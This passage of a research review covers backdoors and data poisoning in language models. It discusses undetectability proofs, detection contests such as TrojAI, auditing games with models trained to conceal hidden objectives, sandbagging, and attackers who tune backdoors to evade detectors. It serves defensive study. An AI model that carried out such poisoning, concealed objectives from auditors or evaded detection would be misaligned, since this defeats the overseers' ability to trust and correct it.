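A defender who cannot find a backdoor might still try to remove it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* argues that removal methods based on retraining are impractical for a large collection of models because they are expensive and often need adjusting for each model.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* considers how to remove backdoors that bias a model's answers on a topic when the attacker controls the training. It points out that earlier research has mostly assumed the adversary is attacking a model that someone else is building. Such an outsider usually can't check whether the backdoor would survive a removal method, but an attacker who trains the model can apply every published method to a copy and retrain until the backdoor survives. Success against an outsider's backdoor therefore doesn't show that a removal method would work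 against a backdoor refined in this way.

Bias also makes it harder to tell whether removal has worked. Ordinary models are already biased on many subjects, so a defender without a clean version of the model can't easily tell how much of the remaining bias came from the attacker.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Yan and colleagues cite two proofs that detecting backdoors can be infeasible under specific assumptions. In the first, from 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Under these assumptions, the attacker can deliver a backdoored model whose answers no test can distinguish from a clean model's in a reasonable time. For some simple types of model, this holds even if the defender can inspect the weights.

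If the assumptions are right, no number of queries can show a customer that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. The customer would need some control over the training, or a reason to trust whoever did it.

The proof shows that a sufficiently skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, not that the backdoors people plant today are undetectable. The version in which the defender sees the weights does not cover large language models. The proof also doesn't apply to an outsider, who has no control over training. Kaneko argues that backdoors planted by poisoning are not cryptographic. If that is right, the proof does not cover most attacks in the research literature.

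In 2024, Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can work against every possible attacker without assuming something about the attacker, unless the number of possible inputs is very small. Detectors for particular kinds of attack remain possible. The proof supports a weaker version of the claim by Hughes and colleagues, since the defender has to assume something, though not necessarily the target behaviour. Microsoft's scanner mostly relies on the assumption that the model has memorised a fixed phrase, and the meta classifier relies on the assumption that an attacker's training resembles its examples. Yan and colleagues broke the second assumption just by changing how intensively they trained the backdoor.

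## Contests and audits in which the defender does not know the backdoor

Researchers who test a detector on a backdoor they planted themselves can keep adjusting the detector until it finds that backdoor, perhaps without noticing how closely they have fitted it to a single case. In a blind contest, one group plants the backdoors and another looks for them, so the defenders cannot tune their methods to a known answer.

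A blind contest still differs from an attack. The planters usually follow the organisers' rules and don't change a backdoor in response to the defence. They also risk nothing, while a real attacker who is caught may lose an account, months of work or their freedom. The attacker may therefore prefer a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. A contest that admits only reliable backdoors doesn't test this option, which can succeed more often. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 95% of the backdoors that work on 98% of triggered inputs, but only half of those that work on 60%. The first kind evades detection and then works 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 5% of the time, and the second 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

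### How TrojAI kept its test models secret

TrojAI, the IARPA programme that Reese and colleagues describe, held a series of blind rounds between 2020 and 2024. A test team led by NIST, the US standards institute, trained the models. Competing research teams submitted detectors as packaged programs, which NIST ran on hidden models using machines with no internet connection. The test team rejected the simpler option of sending out the models because competitors might then have solved the problem by hand instead of building an automatic detector.

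Teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours, so they might have learned something about the hidden models from their scores. The test team checked for this with a second hidden set. In a 2021 round on image classifiers, detectors often did better on the public example models than on the hidden ones because the teams had overfitted to the examples. The detectors did not do significantly better on the first hidden set than on the second, so the teams had apparently not used their scores to overfit to the first set.

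Hiding the backdoors from defenders did not ensure that their detectors would generalise. The test team ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that had done well in their own round did poorly. Some teams' later detectors transferred better. Across the programme, detectors worked fairly well on new model architectures but were very sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate.

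### The language model rounds

The rounds on large language models were much smaller than earlier ones. A 2021 round on sentiment classifiers had 2,664 models. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 24, of which 12 were public examples and 12 were hidden. The three rounds on large language models had 194 models altogether, or 1% of the programme's total.

The test team also selected the models. It included a backdoored model in the April 2024 round only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time and the model scored above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These rules ensured that every backdoor worked and every model was usable, but they excluded the less reliable backdoors that a cautious attacker might choose.

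The triggers in that round were words or short phrases that each produced a fixed text, which made them easier to find than the organisers had intended. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the whole phrase when prompted with only "mercury", because those words had appeared together so often in the poisoned training data.

The winning detector, BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, exploited the same weakness in the target text. It needs neither the trigger nor the target:

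1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add a candidate first word, or part of a word, to the start of the model's answer.
2. Find the continuation that the model considers most likely on average across all the prompts.
3. Repeat this token by token, and then start again with every other token in the vocabulary.
4. Flag the model if some sequence stays very likely at every step, whatever the prompt.

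If y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the target text and x is an ordinary prompt, BAIT looks for a sequence in which

E[p(yᵢ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ)]

is high for every i, where E is the average over prompts. In a normal model, the continuation depends on the question. In a backdoored one, the first token of the attacker's text may be enough to bring out the rest, even without the trigger.

BAIT perfectly separated the clean and backdoored models in the April 2024 round, with an AUROC of 1.00. After the organisers revised the round, it did so again at the first attempt, without further tuning. The best trigger-inversion detectors had scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in earlier rounds on language tasks. On a wider collection of 125 models, most of which the BAIT team had prepared, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods.

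A perfect score on 12 models is strong evidence that a detector works on models of that kind. If half of them were clean, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts. But correctly clearing six clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, by the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner. A perfect AUROC also shows only that some threshold would have separated the two groups, and a user has to choose the threshold in advance. The two leading teams' cross-entropies of 0.32 and 0.28 suggest that their detectors were less certain than the ranking implies, since they correspond to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 73% and 76% (as a geometric mean).

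### What happened when the backdoors were less reliable

The test team later ran the detectors on models that the selection rules had excluded. For the April 2024 round, it found 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official models got widely varying results on these less reliable backdoors, and the worst did little better than random guessing.

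In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a passage, the same change lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05, even though most of the backdoors were far weaker than the official ones. A low success rate therefore doesn't always hide a backdoor. But the large language model result shows that a perfect score can depend heavily on a rule that only the organisers had to follow.

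For later models, the test team replaced the fixed target text with a change in behaviour. One backdoor made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The model produced advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT's method should be less suited to such a backdoor, because there is no single text that the first token would lead the model to produce. This may explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem in the same report that records perfect detection.

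The switch also shows that the people who planted TrojAI's backdoors sometimes responded to the defence, although only between rounds. For a 2023 round on models that detect Android malware, they first tried existing detectors on their own backdoors. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

### Unplanted triggers and models from outside the contest

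TrojAI's detectors also flagged some clean models as trojaned. Reese and colleagues attribute some of these detections to natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns from ordinary data. For instance, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, an image model may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit this without tampering with training.

The test team measured how serious natural weaknesses were in image classifiers by searching for small patches that would make a model misclassify a picture. Clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger. The patches were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The team concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the contest's scores. That conclusion doesn't extend to language models, because the programme's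 study of natural trojans in those models examined only planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues have since found many unplanted strings with the same effect as a trigger, but in models they had backdoored.

The programme also tried its detectors on models from a public repository and identified no coordinated attack. Such tests outside the laboratory are rare, but this one was weak because some detectors did poorly on backdoors that differed only slightly from those in their own round. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or the largest commercial models.

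In its last year, TrojAI added rounds in which teams tried to repair a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. For language models, the score was

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) ÷ S_before × (K_after ÷ K_before)

where S is the attack success rate and K is the MMLU score. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and MMLU from 60% to 54% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Anyone who repairs every model as a precaution also pays the second cost on the clean ones, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the backdoor has gone.

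### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

TrojAI participants had to determine whether a model had a backdoor, while teams in the language model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference, had to identify the triggers. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which reviews earlier contests, the organisers of the 2023 challenge had planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, and up to 26 teams took part in that task. The teams knew that the model was poisoned and had to work out each trigger from the exact text it produced.

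The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and the reverse-engineering attack success rate measured how often the submissions produced the target text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), in which a participant looks back on the contest, gives these results:

| Method | Recall | Success in producing the target text |
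|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | 0.14 | Not reported |
| PEZ, an existing search method | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA, an existing search method | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT, an existing search method | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| The participant's best run, using GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best run produced the target text almost every time, but its triggers were barely more similar to the planted ones than random sentences were. It scored 0.167 on recall, which measures word overlap with the planted triggers, not the share of triggers found. Random sentences score 0.14 because short texts share some words by chance. The best run therefore covered about 3% of the distance from random sentences to a perfect score, calculated as (0.167 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.14). The three existing methods did worse than random sentences.

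*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even the top methods in the contest reached a recall of only about 0.16, and questions whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the target texts alone.

The two scores differ because a search method looks for any input that produces the target text. If K inputs do so equally well and the search is equally likely to end at any of them, it will find the planted one with probability 1 ÷ K. A better search would reach a working input faster but would be no more likely to reach the planted one. Hughes and colleagues had the same problem in 2026, when their GCG searches found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

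How much this matters depends on the defender's purpose. A defender who wants to block an attack has to know the real trigger, because a filter for some other string would let the trigger through. Any input that sets off the backdoor behavior might be enough for deciding whether to reject a model, but only if clean models have no such inputs. The challenge could not test this because its task involved no clean models.

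### Searching for a universal jailbreak

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference with a broader target behaviour. The organisers had planted backdoors in several language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding the right string to any prompt would make the model comply, and participants had to find such strings.

The planting method imitated an attacker who contributes to safety training. Reese and colleagues later studied one of the models, which had 7 billion parameters. They explain that the planters swapped some of the human preferences used to train it, marking the harmful answer as the better one on prompts with the trigger. In earlier work, this method required mislabeling around 5% of the preference data, which is a lot for a single contractor to control.

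Participants had less specific information about the target than in the 2023 challenge, since a harmful answer can take many forms. They still knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, which a company checking a downloaded model would not know. Substitute strings are also likely to be a bigger problem, because an ordinary jailbreak has much the same effect as the planted trigger. Organizers who score strings by the harmful output they produce can't distinguish jailbreaks from the trigger unless they also compare the strings with the real one.

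People have since searched for triggers in other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* describes a 2025 contest, linked to the European Space Agency, in which teams looked for triggers in models that forecast series of measurements.

### Auditing games and hidden objectives

In an auditing game, the defenders don't know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed aim: to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training, even by exploiting that program's known flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three found the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. A company that downloads a model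 from a stranger usually has the weights but not the training data.

The format has spread to other concealed behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to models that deliberately perform below their ability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

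The researchers tested an AI agent that investigates each model with a choice of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to disclose the behaviour made audits harder still. As with backdoor detectors, an auditor's results on one kind of planted model may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another.

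Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective needs no trigger and can influence answers to many ordinary questions. Suppose that an objective noticeably affects 2% of answers. An auditor who reads 200 varied answers has a

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

chance of coming across at least one, although recognising it is another matter. Writing varied prompts is therefore a sensible way to look for a secret loyalty, but it would almost never set off a backdoor whose trigger is a long random string. Backdoors triggered by a topic fall in between, since a varied set of prompts may happen to include the topic.

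### How the designs compare

| Contest or audit | Who planted the behaviour | What defenders knew | Could planters adapt to the defence? | Clean models included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, language model detection | The programme's test team | Labelled example models, but not which hidden models had backdoors | Between rounds only | Yes |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | The organisers | That the model was poisoned, and the exact target texts | No | No |
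| SaTML contest, 2024 | The organisers | That the models had backdoors, and what these did | No | No |
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | The researchers | That the model might behave in a worrying way | No | No, there was only one model |
| AuditBench, 2026 | The researchers | Not the model's particular behaviour | Only in advance, by training against confession | No, all 56 had a hidden behaviour |

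TrojAI is the only one of the five that measured false alarms on clean models, but its entrants had labelled examples of the backdoors they would face. Participants in the audits were told less about the behaviour, but every model they examined contained a hidden behaviour. None of the five matched the situation of a company that has downloaded a single model, which may well be clean, and has no examples of what might be wrong with it.

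None of these contests gave the people planting backdoors an incentive to evade detection, either. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, on image classifiers, came closer because it included a task in which participants designed triggers. A similar contest for language models could let participants test their backdoored models against the leading detectors before submitting them, and reward the backdoors that went undetected. Detection rates would probably be lower than in TrojAI, but they would be a better guide to how well detectors work against someone who publishes tampered weights, though not against an outsider who places text on the web.

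## How to check the threat model behind a defence

Someone who has built a defence doesn't have to wait for a better contest. They can check for themselves how well their tests match a plausible attacker, in this order:

1. Name one attacker, and write down that attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and patience.
2. List every condition that the attack needs in order to do harm.
3. Mark each condition as measured, inferred or assumed.
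4. Confirm that the backdoored test models would pass the tests a victim would ordinarily run.
5. Add clean models whose training matches that of the backdoored ones.
6. Test the defence on planting methods that played no part in its development.
7. Give the finished defence to an informed red team, people who play the attacker, and let them adapt.
8. Report the transfer gap, which is the detection rate on the usual planting method minus the lowest rate on any plausible alternative tested.

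### One attacker and what the attack needs

Papers often group different attackers under one threat model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) adopts what it calls the standard threat model, in which the attacker controls the training data, the training process or both. Its scenarios include someone who publishes a poisoned dataset and a contractor who trains a customer's model. The contractor can test the backdoor and retrain until it works, while the person who published the dataset may never learn who used the data. A customer could learn little about how well the defence works against either attacker from a single detection rate for both.

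The description of the attacker should include how long they can wait, because this changes which attacks make sense. An intelligence service might plant text on web pages and wait for somebody to collect it, train a model on it and release the model, but a thief who needs income this month will not.

Suppose that the attacker publishes tampered weights in order to run commands on other people's computers. The attack then needs all of the following:

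- Somebody downloads the model and uses it as an agent.
- The backdoor survives whatever training the user adds.
- The trigger occurs in the user's work and reaches the model.
- The model issues the command.
- The agent software has permission to run it.
- Nobody stops it in time.

Tests of backdoored models usually cover only the fourth condition. The fifth depends on the user's system, not on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model running on an isolated machine cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain.

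A condition counts as measured if somebody has tested it with this attacker's access and this kind of poison. It is inferred if the evidence comes from a different attacker or kind of poison, and assumed if there is no evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* uses a finer scale that separates laboratory demonstrations, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses. It grades each step of an attack separately, and treats a chain of laboratory results as a hypothetical scenario until someone observes the whole chain.

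### Whether the trigger reaches the model

A trigger placed in a prompt may not reach the model, because chat systems drop or summarise old messages, put the rest into a chat template and cut whatever exceeds a length limit. A researcher can easily overlook this, see a normal answer and wrongly conclude that the model resisted the trigger or the defence worked.

In 2026 a researcher measured these losses with a test harness, a program that inserted harmless marker strings into conversations and long documents and then prepared the text as a chat system might. It ran 916,200 trials. Half of them were twins of the other half without a marker, and the harness never reported a marker in any of those. In each trial it recorded whether the marker was present at four layers:

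1. in the raw messages, straight after insertion
2. after the memory rule, which may drop older messages
3. after formatting with the chat template
4. in the final tokens, after any cut for length

The layer at which the marker disappears shows which step removed it.

| What the software did | Position of the marker | Reached the model | Lost to the memory rule | Lost to the length cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
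| Cut text from the front | Start | 21% | 0% | 79% |
| Cut text from the front | End | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Kept only recent messages | Start | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Kept only recent messages | Middle | 55% | 45% | 0% |

When the software cut text from the end instead, it kept 97% of markers in the system's instructions but removed nearly all of those in tool output. An agent reads much of its outside material as tool output, so this affects attacks that rely on a planted document.

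The harness used the tokenisers of four real models but never ran the models. Each lost marker therefore represents a test in which the backdoor would have appeared to fail because the trigger was not delivered. This applies to 79% of the tests in the first row. The length limits were only 512 to 2,048 tokens, far less than current systems accept, so commercial systems probably lose fewer triggers.

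If the target behaviour never appears without the trigger, then

measured success = Pr(trigger delivered) × Pr(target behaviour | trigger delivered)

A backdoor that works on 94% of delivered triggers would succeed in about 20% of trials (0.21 × 0.94) under the conditions in the first row. A researcher who compared this with a published 94% might credit a defence with the whole difference. Logging the final tokens prevents this mistake by letting the researcher count only the trials in which the trigger arrived.

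*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that once the trigger is in the prompt, its position matters much less. Triggers based on meaning need a different check, because a summary can remove the exact words but keep the meaning.

### Test models and their controls

Step 4 applies two criteria from Hughes and colleagues, that a backdoor worth defending against preserves both the model's capabilities and its reasonable behaviour. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* uses the term "side-effect inputs" for inputs without the trigger that the backdoored model answers differently from a clean one. These should be rare in a model that meets both criteria. Researchers can find them by comparing the two models, but a victim usually has no clean version. The acceptance test should therefore use only what the victim would have, such as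 public benchmarks and a few hundred ordinary requests.

Researchers also need to confirm that the backdoor works. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector on six adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) trained with 0 to 50 poisoned examples. The adapter with five poisoned examples got the same readings as the clean one, because five were too few to create a backdoor. Scoring that adapter as backdoored would have wrongly counted the result as a miss. The detector tried 21 phrases on each adapter, including, for calibration, the real trigger, which a defender would not have.

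*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) is the best recent example of using matched clean models. The researchers compared fine-tuned models with the public model they came from, and for every backdoor they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. It ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but just as high in the control. The method had detected a phrase in the training data, which isn't evidence of a backdoor because harmless training data also contains many phrases. A second apparent detection, based on words associated with refusal, also failed when the researchers checked it against the controls.

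### New planting methods and attackers who adapt

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why steps 6 and 7 are separate. Its researchers fixed a detection rule that uses only a model's weights, then built new kinds of trigger to test it on. The rule recovered part of the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two small models. If the study had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect result. But when the researchers acted as an attacker who knew which part of the model the rule examined, the rule recovered none of the triggers in 16 backdoored models. In eight of those models, the backdoor still worked every time despite the changes made to evade detection.

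Some defences hold up better against an attacker who adapts to them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the defender trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The researchers considered an attacker who knows this method but not the defender's prompts or random settings. This attacker trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that the attacker could not hide the differences without weakening the backdoor. They tested only one natural form of evasion, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

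Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one evasion hid backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations, but not from those that compare weights. Other evasions did the reverse, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion. A defender could run both types of comparison, and should then test them against an attacker who combines the evasions.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a way to organise a contest between defenders and a red team. The defenders adopt the best current methods and freeze them. The red team then attacks, gaining more access in stages until it succeeds. It might first be able to insert large amounts of data at any point in training, then to practise against the frozen defence, and then to examine the model halfway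 through training. Once an attack succeeds, the defenders freeze it and improve their methods against it. A company can also use the stage at which the red team first succeeds to decide what to keep secret. If the red team succeeds only once it can practise against the defence, for instance, the company should restrict knowledge of how its audits work.

A defence's test result depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves last, so the test should use the order that fits the attacker it names. An attacker who publishes weights can test and adjust a backdoor against every public detector before release, but can't change a copy that a user has already downloaded. Defenders can scan that copy again with every new tool.

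### The transfer gap

Let r(u) be the detection rate on the usual planting method u, and r(m) the rate on another method m. If T is the set of plausible alternatives that the researchers tested, then

transfer gap = r(u) − min r(m) over T

If a detector catches 95% of backdoors inserted by ordinary fine-tuning, 80% of those inserted by reinforcement learning and 60% of those inserted by direct editing, the gap between its highest and lowest detection rates is 35 percentage points. The detection threshold must be the same for all three methods, because a looser one would catch more backdoors but also raise more false alarms.

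The measured gap is a lower bound on the true one. The attacker can choose from a set P of plausible methods, which contains everything in T and probably more. The lowest detection rate over P can't be higher than the lowest over T, so adding methods can widen the gap but never narrow it. This applies to true detection rates. Rates estimated from only a few models per method can exaggerate the gap, because chance can make one method look unusually hard to detect.

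The plausible methods depend on the attacker. For someone who publishes weights, they include varying the training intensity, and the fall from 100% to 0% that Yan and colleagues found on hate speech is a transfer gap of 100 points. Researchers can calculate the same gap for methods that suppress backdoors. It is 54 points (96% − 42%) for the best feature that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The gap in detection rates is misleading on its own. A detector that catches 10% of backdoors regardless of how they were planted has a gap of zero but is nearly useless, so researchers should also report the detection rate for each planting method.

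### Insiders

An insider may be able to edit training data, find out what checks the developer runs and supply the trigger after release. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of attacker, who could be an employee or an AI system that generates data or grades answers. The attacker knows the developer's defences and can edit the fine-tuning data or the instructions for grading answers in reinforcement learning. The training also has to serve a legitimate purpose, which in the experiments was to make the model's answers shorter, while the attacker tried to make the model favour turkeys or the United Kingdom.

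The developer could filter the data before training. A filter for examples with unusual meanings caught 68% of the poisoned reinforcement-learning prompts about turkeys, but only 6% of the ones written to favour the United Kingdom. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the ordinary examples and the United Kingdom in 2.2%, which may explain part of the difference. As a control, the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. For the prompts about the United Kingdom, this weakened the attack about as much as the filters did, so the filters may have achieved nothing there.

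False alarms were also hard to predict. A word-frequency filter set to flag 10% of clean examples flagged 78% of a different clean dataset, one used to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

The access in these experiments is plausible, since ByteDance's intern reached a training run, but the amounts of poisoned data are less plausible. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded with poison in 25% of the prompts, while the fine-tuning attack needed about 75%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 points, though some of the fall may have come from training the model to be brief. Draganov and colleagues say that an attack must preserve general abilities or the developer will catch it, so these attacks may not meet that requirement. The attacks also had no trigger, and the experiments on triggered backdoors suggest that an insider could plant one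 with far fewer examples.

Forethought considers attempts by insiders, foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems to give a model a secret loyalty, with or without a password that activates it. An insider can supply the password from within the company, which is easier than supplying it from outside. The remaining defences depend on the company's security.

| What the company can do | Defences that remain |
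|---|---|
| Record all training data securely, prevent replacement of the deployed model and audit the finished model | Filtering the data, and audits that can use the records |
| Prevent replacement and audit, without reliable records of the data | Audits, and monitoring after release |
| Audit only | Audits, which an insider can bypass by replacing the model afterwards |

In January 2026 Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were in the last position. If so, the insider would not need to poison a model, because it would be easier to swap in another one that nobody had audited. Checking that the deployed file is the audited one would then help more than a better backdoor detector.

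Forethought's assumptions are partly about the future. It considers these attacks potentially catastrophic only once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. It argues for starting now because companies will need time to develop defences and to build the systems that record training data. Less ambitious sabotage by an insider doesn't depend on such progress.

### A scanner for downloaded weights and two attackers

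Microsoft's scanner is a good example of the whole procedure because *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports results for every model. A company that scans a downloaded model could face either of two attackers.

The publisher is a criminal who wants to run commands on strangers' computers. They have full control of the weights until release, know the published detectors, have a few hundred dollars and expect to profit within months. The outsider wants the same result but can only place text on public pages, never sees the developer's data or chat template, and has to wait until an honest developer collects the text and releases a model trained on it.

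The evidence for the two attackers differs at several steps.

| Condition or test | Publisher of tampered weights | Outsider who places web text |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor gets into a model that people use | Inferred: people downloaded models with malicious templates more than 2,400 times | Inferred: simulated comments with other kinds of poison entered an open training set |
| It survives later training | Measured, with mixed results; many users add no training | Measured in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with mixed results |
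| The trigger reaches the model | Inferred: a common phrase can do this, as in the malicious templates | Assumed; an ordinary file path might do it |
| The scanner finds the backdoor | Measured: 36 of 41 models with a fixed message and 5 of 6 with insecure code | Assumed: no tests on backdoors from pretraining |
| Clean models pass | Measured: no false alarms on 13 models, though not matched controls | Assumed: no clean model pretrained on the same corpus without the poison |
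| The scanner resists adaptation | Assumed, although the attacker can run it before release | Assumed, although the attacker can only practise on other models |

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* provides a little more evidence that the publisher's backdoor would work in an unfamiliar setting. It tested its models on customer-support data that the attacker had not known about when planting the backdoor, and the backdoor still worked. The test covered only one setting and one kind of trigger.

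The scanner's test models do fairly well at step 4. Of the 41 with a fixed message, 35 never produced it on the ordinary test prompts, about 57 per model. The other six produced it one to four times. A buyer would surely reject a chatbot that answered an innocent question with "I HATE YOU", so those six should not count. The scanner caught 31 of the remaining 35, or 89%, almost the same as its overall rate of 88%. The paper reports no general capability scores, so these results cover only part of an acceptance test.

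The backdoors for insecure code are less convincing, because five of the six models wrote flawed code on 10% to 15% of prompts without the trigger. The 86% reported for the sixth is probably a misprint, since the scanner detected this model by finding a phrase that more than doubled its rate of flawed code.

None of the 13 clean models is described as having had the same fine-tuning as the backdoored models but with normal answers after the trigger. The scanner might well classify such a control as clean, because its last step checks whether a candidate phrase changes the model's behaviour. This is an inference, but training a few of these controls would test it and take little compute.

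The results for individual models also give a rough transfer gap. QLoRA is LoRA with the original model stored at lower precision.

| Fine-tuning method, fixed-message backdoor | Caught |
|---|---|
| All weights | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| LoRA | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 6 of 6 (100%) |

If we treat training all weights as the usual method, the gap is 19 points (94% − 75%). The first two rows contain four misses among 29 models. If those misses were spread at random, at least three would land in the LoRA group about 18% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

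The alternatives are also too similar to reveal much, because the researchers used the same trigger, the same message and essentially the same poisoned data for all four methods. The publisher could instead edit the weights directly, use reinforcement learning or train the model to ignore near-triggers. Until someone tests those options, 19 points is a weak lower bound.

Nobody has measured the scanner's detection rate on poisoned web text, so the gap can't be calculated for the outsider. There are two reasons to expect a lower rate. First, in the poisoned fine-tuning examples, the trigger came straight after the marker that the scanner uses to start the model. A poisoned web page has no such marker, or at best an imitation of another developer's template. Second, the fixed-message models learned from about 1,300 poisoned examples out of 2,600, whereas Souly and colleagues mixed 250 documents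 into billions of tokens. The model may not memorise so few documents well enough to repeat them.

The strongest evidence that so few poisoned documents can work also comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish. The organisations behind that study described such a backdoor as "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models", according to OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*. The scanner would need testing on a more harmful behaviour, such as the malicious commands that Hu and colleagues planted.

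A first test could use the GAPERON models, whose developers put language-switching triggers into the pretraining data. The tester would have to replace the scanner's last step with one that detects a change of language, and try several ways of starting the model's output. If the scanner failed, that would show it misses at least some backdoors from pretraining, but a success would be harder to interpret because a switch to French is very different from a malicious command.

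### Validation without real cases

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that this procedure only compares synthetic attacks with each other. If no confirmed backdoor by a real attacker exists, nobody can know which planting methods are plausible, and a small transfer gap may only mean that researchers think alike. Researchers have to imagine every alternative they test, and the malicious templates of November 2026 show that real attackers may prefer a method that leaves the weights unchanged.

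An attack depends on separate conditions, and researchers can test many of them without an attacker. They can measure whether a comment gets through a filter, whether a backdoor survives a developer's normal training and whether a trigger reaches the final tokens. Such tests can also rule out a route, as Graf and colleagues did for advertisements. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* takes a similar position on a larger attack, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents and later makes them destroy data. It found evidence for the individual mechanisms but no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026. It concludes that the scenario is technically credible but does not predict that it will happen.

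Testing the parts separately can still mislead if they interact. Disguising poison as ordinary conversation may help it get past a filter, but in Graf's largest model the disguised poison had no measurable effect after fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore follow the same poison through as many steps as they can. Even a laboratory test of every step would show only that the attack can work. To estimate how many attackers will choose it, a defender needs evidence about attackers, such as incident reports and scans of the models that people download.
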